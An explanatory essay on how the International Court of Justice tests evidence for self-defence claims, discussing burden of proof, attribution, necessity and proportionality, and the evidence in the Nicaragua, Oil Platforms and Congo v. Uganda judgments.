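# How the International Court of Justice tests the evidence behind claims of self-defence

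## The law on self-defence and the three judgments

In international law, self-defence is a state's use of armed force in response to an armed attack. The state itself first decides whether force is justified, often within a few days and using intelligence it may be unwilling to publish. If the dispute comes before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, judges decide the same question years later from what the two governments have submitted.

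In the *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice ruled long after the events it had to judge. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the United States flag, near Kuwait harbour. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf three days later. Iran sued in November 1992, and the Court ruled on 6 November 2003, sixteen years after the missile strike. By then the evidence included satellite images, reports by opposing experts and the testimony of two Kuwaiti officers, dated 1997.

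### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. Under the first, the Security Council, a body of fifteen member states, may decide on military action to restore peace. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto such a decision.

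The other is self-defence, for which a state needs nobody's permission. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Individual self-defence means a state defending itself. Collective self-defence means one state defending another, and it requires a request from the state that regards itself as the victim.

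In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the Court held that only the victim of an "armed attack" may invoke the right of self-defence, and that only the gravest forms of force count as armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force, and have a sound legal complaint about it, without gaining a right to respond with force in self-defence.

Lawyers also disagree about when the right of self-defence arises. Some read Article 51 literally and say it arises only once an attack has occurred. Others hold that the Charter left in place an older right to act against an attack that is about to happen, called anticipatory self-defence. In all three cases the state that had used force said it was responding to attacks already made, so the judges did not have to settle the point.

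Article 51 also requires a state that acts in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately. The United States did so on the day of each of its two attacks on the Iranian platforms. In its letter of 19 October 1987, it said that the missile was a Silkworm, a type of anti-ship missile, and that Iranian forces had fired it from Iraqi territory they occupied. It also accused the forces stationed on one platform of tracking American convoys by radar, helping to lay mines in their path and firing at helicopters. In its letter of 18 April 1988, sent after a mine had damaged an American warship, it claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently manufactured the mines found in the area. Such a report commits a government to an account of the facts before anyone outside has tested it. When the International Court of Justice examined the evidence, it set out both letters at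 length and used them to establish which attacks the United States had claimed to be answering.

Customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, adds two conditions that are not in the text of Article 51. Force in self-defence must be necessary to answer the attack, and it must be proportionate, meaning no greater than the answer requires. The Court endorsed both conditions in 1986 and applied them again in 2003, when it described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective".

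The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) shows how the Court applied the conditions of necessity and proportionality to particular facts. The choice of target bears on necessity. The United States offered no evidence of military activity on two of the platform complexes it attacked, and the judges were not satisfied that attacking oil platforms was a necessary response to either the missile or the mine. The raid of October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an Iranian armed attack. The operation of April 1988 would have been disproportionate in any event, because a mine had damaged one warship without sinking it or killing anyone, and American forces had responded with a much wider action in which they also destroyed two Iranian frigates.

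### The International Court of Justice

The Charter established the Court in June 1945, and the Court began work in April 1946 at the Peace Palace in The Hague, according to *The Court*, the introduction on its website. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms. Only states can bring or defend a case. The Court explains in its answers to common questions that it has no prosecutor and cannot take up a dispute or investigate the acts of governments on its own initiative.

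The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. A state may consent long in advance, for example by signing a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court, and the terms of that consent limit what the judges may decide. Iran based its case on its 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States, which neither government had mentioned at the time of the attacks. Iran therefore had to present the destruction of its platforms as a breach of the freedom of commerce between the two countries. Self-defence became relevant because the treaty permitted measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

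The judges' decision to go so far into the law of force by this route is disputed. They reasoned that the two governments had originally quarrelled over whether the attacks were legal, and that both sides agreed the question was important. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic article on the judgment, concludes that the judges were wrong to take the case on, or at least to handle it as they did, and that they dealt with self-defence inadequately.

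In each of the three cases, the state that had used force was the defendant. It was also the claimant state in the sense that it claimed self-defence and had to support that claim.

Proceedings at the Court can last from a few weeks to several years (UN News, 2024), and cases about force tend towards the upper end. Iran and the United States spent the first four years of their case arguing over whether the Court could hear it. The United States then filed a counter-claim, both governments obtained extensions of their deadlines, and the main hearings opened only in February 2003. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda on 23 June 1999 (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*, 2005) and waited six and a half years for the judgment. Nicaragua received its judgment in a little over two years, in a case in which the United States stopped taking part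 after losing the argument on jurisdiction.

A judgment binds the two states and neither can appeal, although either may ask for a revision if a new and possibly decisive fact comes to light. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto enforcement. The United States used its veto after losing to Nicaragua in 1986, and Nicaragua never received compensation.

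### Burden, standard and attribution

All courts have to deal with facts that nobody can establish for certain, and three terms describe how they do it. Suppose a shopkeeper finds one morning that a vehicle has smashed her window, and she sues a local courier firm.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact remains unproved. Here the shopkeeper bears it. If the evidence leaves open whether one of the firm's vans or some other vehicle hit the window, the firm wins, and the court does not have to work out who was responsible.

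The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the court treats a fact as proved. Suppose a neighbour's camera recorded a white van, of the model the firm uses, reversing towards the shop at the right hour, but the number plate is illegible. On the balance of probabilities, the shopkeeper needs to show only that her version is more likely than not, and she may succeed if the firm owns most of the white vans in town. Under a stricter standard, she would probably lose on the same recording.

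Attribution means showing that a particular party is legally responsible for an act. With a clear picture of the van's number plate, the shopkeeper must still show that the firm is responsible for the damage. A thief may have taken the van that night, or an employee may have borrowed it to move his own furniture, and in either case the firm can argue that it was not responsible.

A government that pleads self-defence must prove that the state it blames was responsible for the attack. In the tanker case the International Court of Justice placed this burden on the United States. The Court did not need to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the evidence did not establish that Iran had. Attributing an attack to a state is even harder when the attackers are rebels or militias, because the state may be supplying them, merely tolerating them or unable to stop them, and the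 legal consequences differ. A plea of self-defence can fail because the government cannot prove who was responsible, even where nobody doubts that an attack took place.

### The three cases

The Nicaragua case arose from the United States' campaign against the left-wing Sandinista government in the early 1980s. The United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting that government, and in 1983 and 1984 it attacked Nicaraguan ports and a naval base and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It claimed collective self-defence, chiefly on behalf of El Salvador, arguing that Nicaragua was supplying weapons to Salvadoran insurgents. A reservation to the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they decided the case mainly under customary law. On 27 June 1986 they rejected the self-defence claim by twelve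 votes to three. They held that supplying arms to the opposition in another state was not an armed attack, and found that El Salvador had asked for help only in 1984, well after the United States had begun to intervene. They also held that the United States had breached the customary bans on force and intervention and owed Nicaragua reparation.

Oil Platforms arose from the war between Iran and Iraq, which spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf from 1984. After the missile strike on the Sea Isle City, the United States attacked platforms in Iran's Reshadat complex. On 14 April 1988 the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine near Bahrain, injuring ten sailors, and four days later American forces attacked the Salman and Nasr complexes. The United States claimed individual self-defence on both occasions. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that Iraq was to blame. The International Court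 of Justice found the evidence insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile and inconclusive on whether it had laid the mine. It held by fourteen votes to two that the treaty's security clause could not justify the American attacks. The Court nevertheless rejected Iran's claim for reparation because the attacks had not interrupted any commerce that the treaty protected. Earlier Iraqi raids had already put the Reshadat platforms out of production, and by April 1988 an American embargo had stopped direct trade in Iranian crude oil. The Court also rejected the American counter-claim for reparation for Iranian attacks on shipping.

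In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice considered the presence of Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda said that its troops were there with Congolese consent from May 1997 until 11 September 1998, that they acted in self-defence from then until 10 July 1999, and that a ceasefire agreement signed at Lusaka renewed the consent after that. It based its plea of self-defence on raids by rebel groups in eastern Congo, which it linked to the Congolese government. The judges did not accept that the raids were attributable to that government. McGuinness (2006) reports that they held Uganda's military activities unlawful from August 1998 to June 2003. They ordered Uganda to make reparation, and they upheld a Ugandan counter-claim that the Congo had violated its duties under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic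 Relations.

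## What the claimant state must prove, and why doubt counts against it

In paragraph 51 of the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the judges set out what the United States had to show before its attacks on the platforms could count as individual self-defence. Any state that makes the same plea can use the paragraph as a checklist:

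1. Someone attacked the state itself.
2. The state that it struck in return was responsible for that attack.
3. The attack was grave enough to be an armed attack.
4. Force was necessary to answer the attack.
5. The force was proportionate to the attack.
6. The object it struck was a legitimate military target.

The state has to establish all six, and the United States failed on more than one.

Because the attack must fall on the state itself, some attacks on its citizens' property do not count. The American-owned ship Texaco Caribbean hit a mine in August 1987, but because it did not fly the American flag, the judges declined to treat an attack on it as an attack on the United States. The Sea Isle City did fly that flag, but the judges observed that it was in Kuwaiti waters and that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at one particular ship.

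The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that an armed attack differs from "a mere frontier incident" in its scale and effects, but it gave no figure for deaths or damage. In 2003 the judges did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be grave enough to count as an armed attack.

The requirement that the target be military is newer. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, describe it as an aspect the judges added to necessity and proportionality in this case. It brings in the law on the conduct of hostilities, which defines what armed forces may attack. The United States argued that Iranian forces used the platforms to watch passing ships, coordinate naval units and launch attacks by helicopter and small boat. Iran admitted to a limited military presence on the Reshadat platforms, which it said was there to defend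 them against Iraqi raids. The evidence did not convince the judges that the military activity on those platforms was as significant as the United States claimed.

### Adding small attacks together

A state may suffer a series of incidents, none grave enough on its own to be an armed attack. Some governments argue that such incidents can together amount to an armed attack. Lawyers often call this the accumulation of events.

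The United States made a version of this argument in Oil Platforms. It argued that the missile strike was an armed attack in its own right, and that a pattern of Iranian force "added to the gravity of the specific attacks". It cited the mines that struck the Bridgeton and the Texaco Caribbean, shots at American helicopters, and the voyage of the Iran Ajr, an Iranian vessel that American forces boarded and accused of laying mines. The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for all the incidents, and asked whether the missile strike, alone or combined with the others, was an armed attack on the United States. They found no persuasive evidence of the shots at the helicopters, and nothing to show that anyone had laid the mines specifically to harm American ships. "Even taken cumulatively", the incidents were not grave enough to be an armed attack.

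The same idea appears briefly in the 1986 judgment. The International Court of Justice attributed several incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to Nicaragua, but said it knew too little about their circumstances and motives to decide whether they amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack.

The judges have therefore considered the argument in two cases without upholding it or ruling it out. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado read the 2003 judgment more strictly. They argue that the judges looked only at actual uses of force and disregarded the American claim that a continuing armed attack justified action to prevent further attacks. Their reading is fair on prevention, which the judges did not address directly. It is less convincing on accumulation, because the judges considered the incidents together before finding them insufficient.

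Adding incidents together, if a court accepted it, would only help a state show that the attack was grave enough. The state would still have to show that the same opponent was responsible for all the incidents and that they were attacks on itself. The 2003 judgment also suggests that a government cannot keep relying on the same incidents indefinitely. On the American raids of April 1988, the judges noted that the United States had cited no new attack on an American-flagged ship since the earlier raid, apart from the mine that hit the Samuel B. Roberts. They then asked whether that one mine was sufficient by itself.

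A state's options are uncertain when the force used against it falls short of an armed attack. In 1986 the Court held that other states may not use force to help the victim, but it did not decide what the victim itself may do. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado think the victim should take the matter to the Security Council, while other scholars would allow it a proportionate armed response.

### Necessity as a strict and objective test

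The United States argued that it had believed in good faith that the attacks were necessary to protect its essential security interests, and that a court should allow a government "a measure of discretion" in such matters. Iran accepted that the safety of American ships and crews was a reasonable interest, but denied that destroying the platforms was necessary to protect it. The Court held in paragraph 73 of its judgment that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion.

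The judges therefore decide for themselves whether force was necessary, even if the government sincerely believed it was. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse a state that fails this test.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice had already rejected the idea that necessity is purely for the government concerned to judge, but it did so by interpreting a treaty. The commercial treaty between the United States and Nicaragua had a security clause almost identical to the one in the Iranian treaty. The Court compared it with the security clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a world trade treaty, which covers action that a government "considers necessary". The clause in the Nicaraguan treaty covered only "necessary" measures, so the Court could review them. In 2003 the Court relied on the general law of self-defence and said it did not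 have to decide how much latitude the Iranian treaty allowed. The strict test therefore applies to a plea of self-defence whether or not such a treaty is involved.

The judges compared the American explanation with what the United States had done at the time. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying and attacks on neutral shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. In October 1987, American forces also attacked a platform that was not in the original plan, as a "target of opportunity". The judges took both facts as signs that the attacks were not necessary. Timing can also count against a claim of necessity. In the Nicaragua case, the United States began its measures in December 1981, or in March 1981 at the earliest. The Salvadoran government had already defeated the rebels' main offensive in January 1981,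 so the judges concluded that necessity could not justify the American action.

To judge proportionality, the Court must also decide what to measure the force against. The United States argued that the damage it caused was not excessive compared with the lives and property it would have lost if Iran had continued its attacks. As Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado point out, the judges instead compared the response with the damage the United States had already suffered. Under that approach, a state cannot justify a larger operation by predicting larger losses.

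### Defending another state

A state that claims collective self-defence must prove that there was an armed attack on the state it says it was defending. It must also prove that this state declared itself the victim of an armed attack and asked for help, as the International Court of Justice held in 1986. The court drew support for the request requirement from the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which American states decide on defensive measures at the request of the state attacked. It reasoned that a victim knows better than anyone whether it has been attacked, and that a third state has no right to act on its own assessment.

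The judges then looked at how the supposed victims had behaved. On 3 April 1984 El Salvador's representative complained to the Security Council of Nicaraguan intervention, but did not say that his country had suffered an armed attack. El Salvador first made that claim publicly in August 1984, when it tried to join the proceedings. Honduras had spoken of aggression, but called for a regional solution and did not mention asking the United States for help. Costa Rica stressed its neutrality. The United States had never sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires. Because the judges were applying customary law, they did not treat that omission as a separate breach, but they found it hard to reconcile with a genuine belief in self-defence.

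These conditions limited how far the United States could rely on attacks on other countries' ships in the Gulf. It referred to such attacks in *Oil Platforms*, but did not claim to have been defending the neutral states.

### Who loses when the evidence leaves the question open

Sometimes the judges hear both sides and still cannot tell what happened. In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice never decided whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. It explained in paragraph 57 that it had only to decide whether the United States had shown that it was the victim of an armed attack by Iran, so it did not need to choose the likelier account.

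A disputed fact can therefore end up in one of three conditions. The table shows who wins the point about the missile in each condition, under the Court's rule and the opposite rule.

| State of the evidence | The state pleading self-defence bears the burden (the Court's rule) | The state complaining of force bears the burden (the opposite rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: Iran fired the missile | United States | United States |
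| Disproved: Iran did not fire it | Iran | Iran |
| Undetermined | Iran | United States |

The two rules give different results only when the evidence is inconclusive. Iran's win on inconclusive evidence does not mean that it was innocent, and the judges did not find Iraq responsible. If the United States had won on this point, it would still have had to meet the next requirement for self-defence. The standard of proof is a separate issue, on which the Court has been less clear.

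At the preliminary stage of the Nicaragua case, the United States had argued that uncertainty of this kind should keep such disputes out of court, because judges cannot establish the facts of an ongoing conflict. Nicaragua replied that the real difficulty was whether the United States was willing to inform the Court fully. In its ruling, the International Court of Justice (1984) said that evidence may be hard to obtain in other situations too, and that judges cannot refuse a case in advance because they expect proof to be lacking. They must hear the case first, and may then reject a party's submission as unproved if it fails to prove a fact that it asserts.

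Two principles explain why the burden of proof falls on the state that pleads self-defence. One is the ordinary rule of international courts, which lawyers call *actori incumbit probatio*. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, an academic article, explains it as the duty of a party that relies on a fact to establish it. A government that says it was attacked must therefore prove the attack.

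The other principle comes from the structure of the law. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) begins with the Charter's ban on force and treats self-defence as an exception to it. The International Court of Justice reasoned in the same order in 1986, when it held that the mining of Nicaraguan waters and the attacks on ports broke the ban unless something justified them, and only then considered self-defence. On this view, the complaining state only has to prove that the other state used force against it. Iran could do this easily because the United States never denied using force.

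The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, applies similar reasoning to justifications in general. According to the commentary in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the complaining state must in principle establish responsibility. Once it has shown conduct that conflicts with an obligation, the burden moves to the state seeking to justify that conduct, which is often the only one that knows all the facts.

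### The case for the opposite rule

In paragraph 57 of its Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice required the United States, which claimed self-defence, to prove the facts showing an armed attack, so doubt about those facts counted against it. The opposing argument is that a state alleging unlawful force is also alleging the absence of self-defence, since force in self-defence is lawful, and should have to prove that too. The United States argued something close to this when it said that the treaty's security clause helped to define the parties' obligations and was not an exception to them. It was arguing about the order in which the judges should take the issues, but the same reasoning could apply to the burden of proof. Paragraph 35 also seems to support the argument, because the Court said there that, to uphold Iran's claim, it had to be satisfied that the American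 actions were not justified. Read without paragraph 57, that would have meant that Iran lost if the justification remained in doubt.

The Court's rule can also be unfair to the victim of an attack. An attacker can conceal what it has done, while the victim has to collect evidence in dangerous conditions and may find very little. The United States, for example, could not recover any fragments of the missile that hit the Sea Isle City. A state that conceals its role well enough can therefore attack another and then win in court when the victim strikes back.

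The International Law Commission's point about knowledge is persuasive for necessity and proportionality, because a government that uses force knows best why it chose its target and which alternatives it considered. The point is much weaker on the question of who fired the missile, since Iran must have known whether its own forces had done so. On that question, the Court's rule has to be justified mainly by the ban on force.

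The opposite rule would nevertheless have worse results. Suppose the United States had attacked both Iranian and Iraqi installations in response to the same missile, and both countries had sued. If the evidence had not shown which country fired it, the United States would have won both cases, although at least one of the countries had not fired the missile. Each country would have had to prove that it had not carried out an attack, which can be very difficult even for an innocent state. The opposite rule would also reward secrecy, because a government that struck first and kept its intelligence to itself would benefit from any remaining doubt. Under the Court's rule, a government that withholds evidence risks losing for lack of proof.

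## Staying away from the Court: the United States in Nicaragua

A government that wants to withhold its evidence can stay away from the hearing. The United States did this in January 1985, after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case. Only Nicaragua appeared when the judges considered the facts and the American plea of self-defence.

### How the United States left the case

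Nicaragua filed its claim on 9 April 1984, and the United States at first took part in the proceedings. It asked the Court to remove the case from its list, and at public hearings in October it argued that the judges had no power to decide the dispute. The judges rejected that argument on 26 November. According to a Court press release, they accepted jurisdiction by eleven votes to five under the two states' general declarations, in which a state agrees in advance that others may sue it, and by fourteen votes to two under a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

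On 18 January 1985 the agent representing the United States before the Court wrote that this ruling was "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and that his government would take no further part in the case. Four days later, Nicaragua's agent told the President of the Court that Nicaragua was maintaining its claim (International Court of Justice, 1985).

The State Department explained the withdrawal in a public statement. A December 1984 draft is in the Reagan Library, in a folder of White House papers titled *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*. Most of the draft is about jurisdiction and the proper role of the Court. The government argued that Nicaragua itself had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction, that the judges had turned El Salvador away without a hearing, and that an ongoing armed conflict was a political problem that no court could resolve. It also complained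 that eleven of the sixteen judges came from countries that did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

The US government also said that much of the evidence of Nicaraguan aggression was "of a highly sensitive intelligence character". It refused to risk national security by presenting such material in public, or before a court with two judges from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Lachs (1986), himself Polish, quoted this refusal with regret in *Separate opinion of Judge Lachs*. He pointed out that a state had raised security risks before the Court as early as the Corfu Channel case of the 1940s.

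The secrecy argument explains only part of what the United States did. A state can withhold particular documents and still appear, argue the law, question the other side's witnesses and rely on whatever it can publish. The United States had already published a good deal, some of which needed expert explanation.

The judges regretted the withdrawal all the more because the United States had taken part until it lost on jurisdiction. They wrote that a state cannot argue that a court has jurisdiction only to declare that it has none. The United States also withdrew its consent to future cases, giving notice in May 1985 to end the 1956 treaty and in October to end its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Neither step affected Nicaragua's claim, because the Court's jurisdiction depends on the consent in force on the day a state files its case.

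### What Article 53 requires

Article 53 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, allows a party to ask the Court to decide in its favour if the other party does not appear or does not defend its case. The judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law".

In paragraph 29 of the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges explained how certain they must be that a claim is sound when one side stays away. They must be as certain of the law as in any other case, but they need convincing evidence of the facts only "so far as the nature of the case permits". The qualification matters because judges can look up the law themselves but usually depend on the parties for the facts. The Court can appoint its own investigators, but it decided not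 to in this case because they might have needed access to several of Nicaragua's neighbours and to the United States, which had refused to appear.

The judges nevertheless did several things for the absent government:

- They applied the American reservation that barred them from using the UN Charter directly, although nobody was there to press it.
- They rejected Nicaragua's argument that the United States had in effect admitted the whole case against it by pleading self-defence.
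- They considered whether the United States might have had a right to respond with force to something less than an armed attack, which it had not claimed, and concluded that it had none.
- They read a State Department booklet, *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*, that the United States had never filed. Its information office in The Hague had simply sent copies to a Court official. Nicaragua's lawyers said that such material was not evidence, but the judges used it within limits.

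The judges also insisted that a party must not profit from its absence. By staying away, the United States lost the chance to cross-examine Nicaragua's five witnesses, and the judges' own questions only partly made up for this. Jennings (1986), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings*, disagreed with the majority on several points but shared its regret that the United States did not appear. He called the absence unfortunate, "perhaps not least for the United States", in a case that depended on complicated facts.

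Article 53 protected the United States by requiring Nicaragua to prove its allegations. It helped much less with the American plea of self-defence, because the United States, which had sent nobody to argue its case, had to establish the armed attack and the other points on the checklist.

An absent state also remains bound by the judgment. Nicaragua had asked for at least 370.2 million dollars in damages, but the judges never fixed an amount. The Court removed the case from its list on 26 September 1991, after Nicaragua discontinued it, according to the Court's published volume of the hearings (International Court of Justice, 1985).

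### Which sources the judges trusted

The judges had newspaper articles, extracts from books, official publications, sworn statements and live witnesses, many of which contradicted one another. Before making any findings, they explained in paragraphs 62 to 70 how much weight they could give each kind of source.

A press report cannot prove a fact by itself, even if the newspaper has high standards, but it can support other evidence and help show that something is public knowledge. In its 1980 judgment on the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran, the Court had accepted the main facts partly because press and broadcast reports were "wholly consistent and concordant".

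Statements by senior officials are most valuable when they acknowledge something that damages their own state. The judges treated such statements as a form of admission, but they also considered how each one reached them. An official record carries more weight than a newspaper quotation, and a translation may change the meaning.

The Court gave less weight to evidence from ministers. Nicaragua called its vice-minister of the interior and its finance minister, and filed a written declaration by its foreign minister. The United States, before it left the case, had filed an affidavit by George Shultz, the Secretary of State. The two sides' accounts were irreconcilable. The judges reasoned that a minister whose country is in a lawsuit about an armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that harms its case. They accepted the parts of such evidence that went against the minister's own state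 or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve", including Shultz's claim that the United States had "abundant evidence" against Nicaragua.

The Court considered witnesses with no stake in the outcome more credible, but only on what they knew directly. It gave little weight to hearsay and did not accept a witness's opinion about what had probably happened as proof.

### Three reports or one

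In paragraph 63 the Court also warned that many reports of the same story may come from a single source, in which case together they have no more value as evidence than the original.

Suppose the judges put the odds that a government sent a shipment of arms at 1 to 1. A newspaper then reports the shipment. Suppose such a report is three times as likely to appear if the shipment took place as if it did not. The report triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second newspaper, with its own reporter and informant, triples them again to 9 to 1, or 90%. A third independent report raises them to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

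Now suppose that all three newspapers relied on the same official briefing. Once the briefing had taken place, the second and third articles would have appeared whether or not the briefing was accurate, so they add no evidence. The odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 75%. If two of the articles shared a source and the third was independent, the odds would be 9 to 1.

The figure of three is only an assumption, and the judges made no such calculation, but the example shows why a court needs to know where reports come from as well as how many there are. An interview with Daniel Ortega, the Nicaraguan leader, appeared in the *New York Times Magazine* in April 1985 and, with slightly different wording, in the Madrid newspaper *ABC* in May.

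Shultz's affidavit, the American government's published papers and some of the press reports may all have drawn on the same intelligence. If a government does not reveal its sources, outsiders cannot tell whether its documents confirm one another or all rely on the same source.

### Arms for the Salvadoran rebels, 1979 to early 1981

The United States accused Nicaragua of supplying weapons, training and headquarters to the rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua's foreign minister denied it and said that his government had intercepted arms shipments many times. The judges took into account that Nicaragua was being asked to prove a negative.

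The judges were satisfied that arms had passed intermittently through Nicaragua to the rebels between July 1979, when the Sandinistas took power, and the early months of 1981. Nicaragua itself provided much of the evidence. It called David MacMichael, who had worked for the CIA from March 1981 to April 1983, to show that American intelligence had detected no arms traffic in that period. He said so, but under questioning by Nicaragua's own lawyer he also said that he had seen evidence of such traffic in late 1980 and very early 1981. When a judge pressed him, he agreed that in his opinion the Nicaraguan government had been involved.

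The other important document was Nicaragua's own record of a meeting in Managua on 12 August 1981, which it handed over at the Court's request. At the meeting, Enders, an American assistant secretary of state, asked Ortega to ensure that the arms flow was "again halted as in March". Ortega did not dispute that Nicaragua had taken steps in March. The *New York Times* later reported him as saying that around that time his government had stopped the use of an airstrip for such activities. The judges treated this reported statement as an admission of certain facts. They also thought that how quickly Nicaragua had closed the route strongly suggested that someone had been using it.

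The Court acknowledged that it did not have full proof of arms traffic through Nicaragua to the armed opposition in El Salvador, but inferred it from several indications that agreed with one another. Most of these came from Nicaragua, which had an interest in denying the traffic, so they were more persuasive than anything the United States had said on its own behalf.

The withdrawal weakened the American evidence for the same period. In February 1981 the State Department had published papers that it said came from two Salvadoran rebel groups. The papers were full of abbreviations and code words, and often mentioned "Lagos", which the United States said meant Nicaragua. The judges could not tell whether this was right without help from American experts, whom the United States could have called as witnesses. The papers were already public, so an expert could probably have explained at least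 some of them without exposing a source.

### The evidence after early 1981

The judges found the evidence for the later period "very weak". That period mattered most because the United States began its campaign against Nicaragua in 1981 and continued it for years.

The American government's main publication on the subject, from July 1984, referred to intelligence reports but did not cite them individually, for fear of revealing sources and methods. The material it included was aerial photographs and a map that American officials said had come from a rebel camp in El Salvador. The map showed arms routes but did not appear to show arms entering El Salvador from Nicaragua. In the 1985 interview, Ortega offered to stop the movement of military aid through Nicaragua. The judges could not tell exactly what he was offering to stop, and given his government's repeated denials, they did not read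 the remark as an admission.

The Court reasoned that if large amounts of arms had still been crossing, someone would have found them, because the United States was using extensive resources to watch air, sea and land traffic in the region. Either the traffic was smaller than the United States claimed, or it was escaping governments that wanted to stop it. If El Salvador, Honduras and the United States could not stop it, nobody could expect Nicaragua, with far fewer resources, to do better. Even proof that arms had crossed Nicaraguan territory would not have shown that its government was responsible, because the Court had held in the Corfu Channel case that control of territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what others were doing there.

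At the meeting in August 1981, Ortega had asked for American reports on the arms flow so that Nicaragua could control it. Enders refused, because sharing them would compromise American sources. The judges concluded that they had "no means of assessing the reality or cogency" of evidence that the United States would not disclose. They also doubted that the evidence existed, because the United States could have used it to intercept the shipments.

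That last step is open to question. An intelligence service may learn that a government is organising shipments without learning when or where they will cross the border, and seizing a shipment can reveal a source. The argument from American surveillance also has a weakness that the judges did not discuss. In September 1980 the American president officially certified, after a review of the intelligence, that Nicaragua was not supporting violence in other countries. The Court found that arms were passing through Nicaragua at around that time. The certification concerned the government's conduct and not traffic in general, and the United States watched the region more closely afterwards. Still, the certification suggests that American officials could miss or discount such traffic.

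The strongest evidence for the American account was a May 1983 report by the Intelligence Committee of the House of Representatives, which Nicaragua itself had filed. The committee had regularly reviewed secret material, and it concluded "with certainty" that a major portion of the arms sent to the rebels by Cuba and other communist countries passed through Nicaragua with the Sandinistas' permission and help. MacMichael had said the opposite about nearly the same years. The judges quoted the report but never explained why they found it less convincing than his testimony. They may have preferred his testimony because they could question him, whereas the committee had given only its conclusions, not the intelligence behind them.

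The Court found that the evidence did not show a significant flow of arms after early 1981, or that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for the flow before or after then.

### Why supplying arms was not an armed attack

The plea of self-defence would have failed even if the United States had proved that Nicaragua was responsible for the arms flow. The Court defined an armed attack using the UN General Assembly's Definition of Aggression, which covers a state that sends armed bands into another country to commit acts as grave as an attack by regular troops, or that has "substantial involvement" in such an operation. The judges held in paragraph 195 that this did not extend to giving rebels weapons or logistical support, though such help might still be unlawful as a threat or use of force or as an intervention in another state's affairs. They therefore held in paragraph 230 that the arms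 flow would not have been an armed attack even at its peak.

The Court assessed American support for the contras in a similar way. It found that arming and training them was a use of force against Nicaragua, while funding alone was an unlawful intervention but not a use of force.

### The raids into Honduras and Costa Rica

The United States also accused Nicaraguan troops of crossing into Honduras and Costa Rica. Before withdrawing from the case, it had filed a Honduran list of 35 incidents between January and August 1982, and protest notes from both countries about later incidents. The judges did not know whether Nicaragua had answered the notes.

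On this point, Nicaragua's silence counted against it. Its agent had denied the attacks in 1984 and promised to deal with them fully when the Court came to the facts, but Nicaragua then concentrated on El Salvador and never returned to the subject. The judges said they were less well informed than they would have liked, but accepted that Nicaragua was responsible for certain incursions. A state that appears before the Court can therefore lose a factual point to one that does not, if it leaves an allegation unanswered.

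The list of dates and places was not enough to prove an armed attack, because it did not show how many soldiers crossed, what they did or why. Witnesses from the region might have supplied these details if the United States had appeared and called them.

### Judge Schwebel's dissent

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1986) gave a very different account of the facts, including a factual appendix of 227 paragraphs. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, argued that the Sandinistas had come to power with help from some of the same kinds of foreign intervention they were now complaining about, and that they had deliberately broken the commitments they had made in return for recognition. He also stressed that the United States had suspended aid to Nicaragua in January 1981, under President Carter, because Nicaragua supported insurgents.

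The point about Carter is a good one, because his administration had little reason to invent a grievance. It had initially favoured the new government and had certified its good conduct only four months before the suspension. But the suspension came during the period when the majority already accepted that arms had been moving, so it is much weaker evidence about the years that followed.

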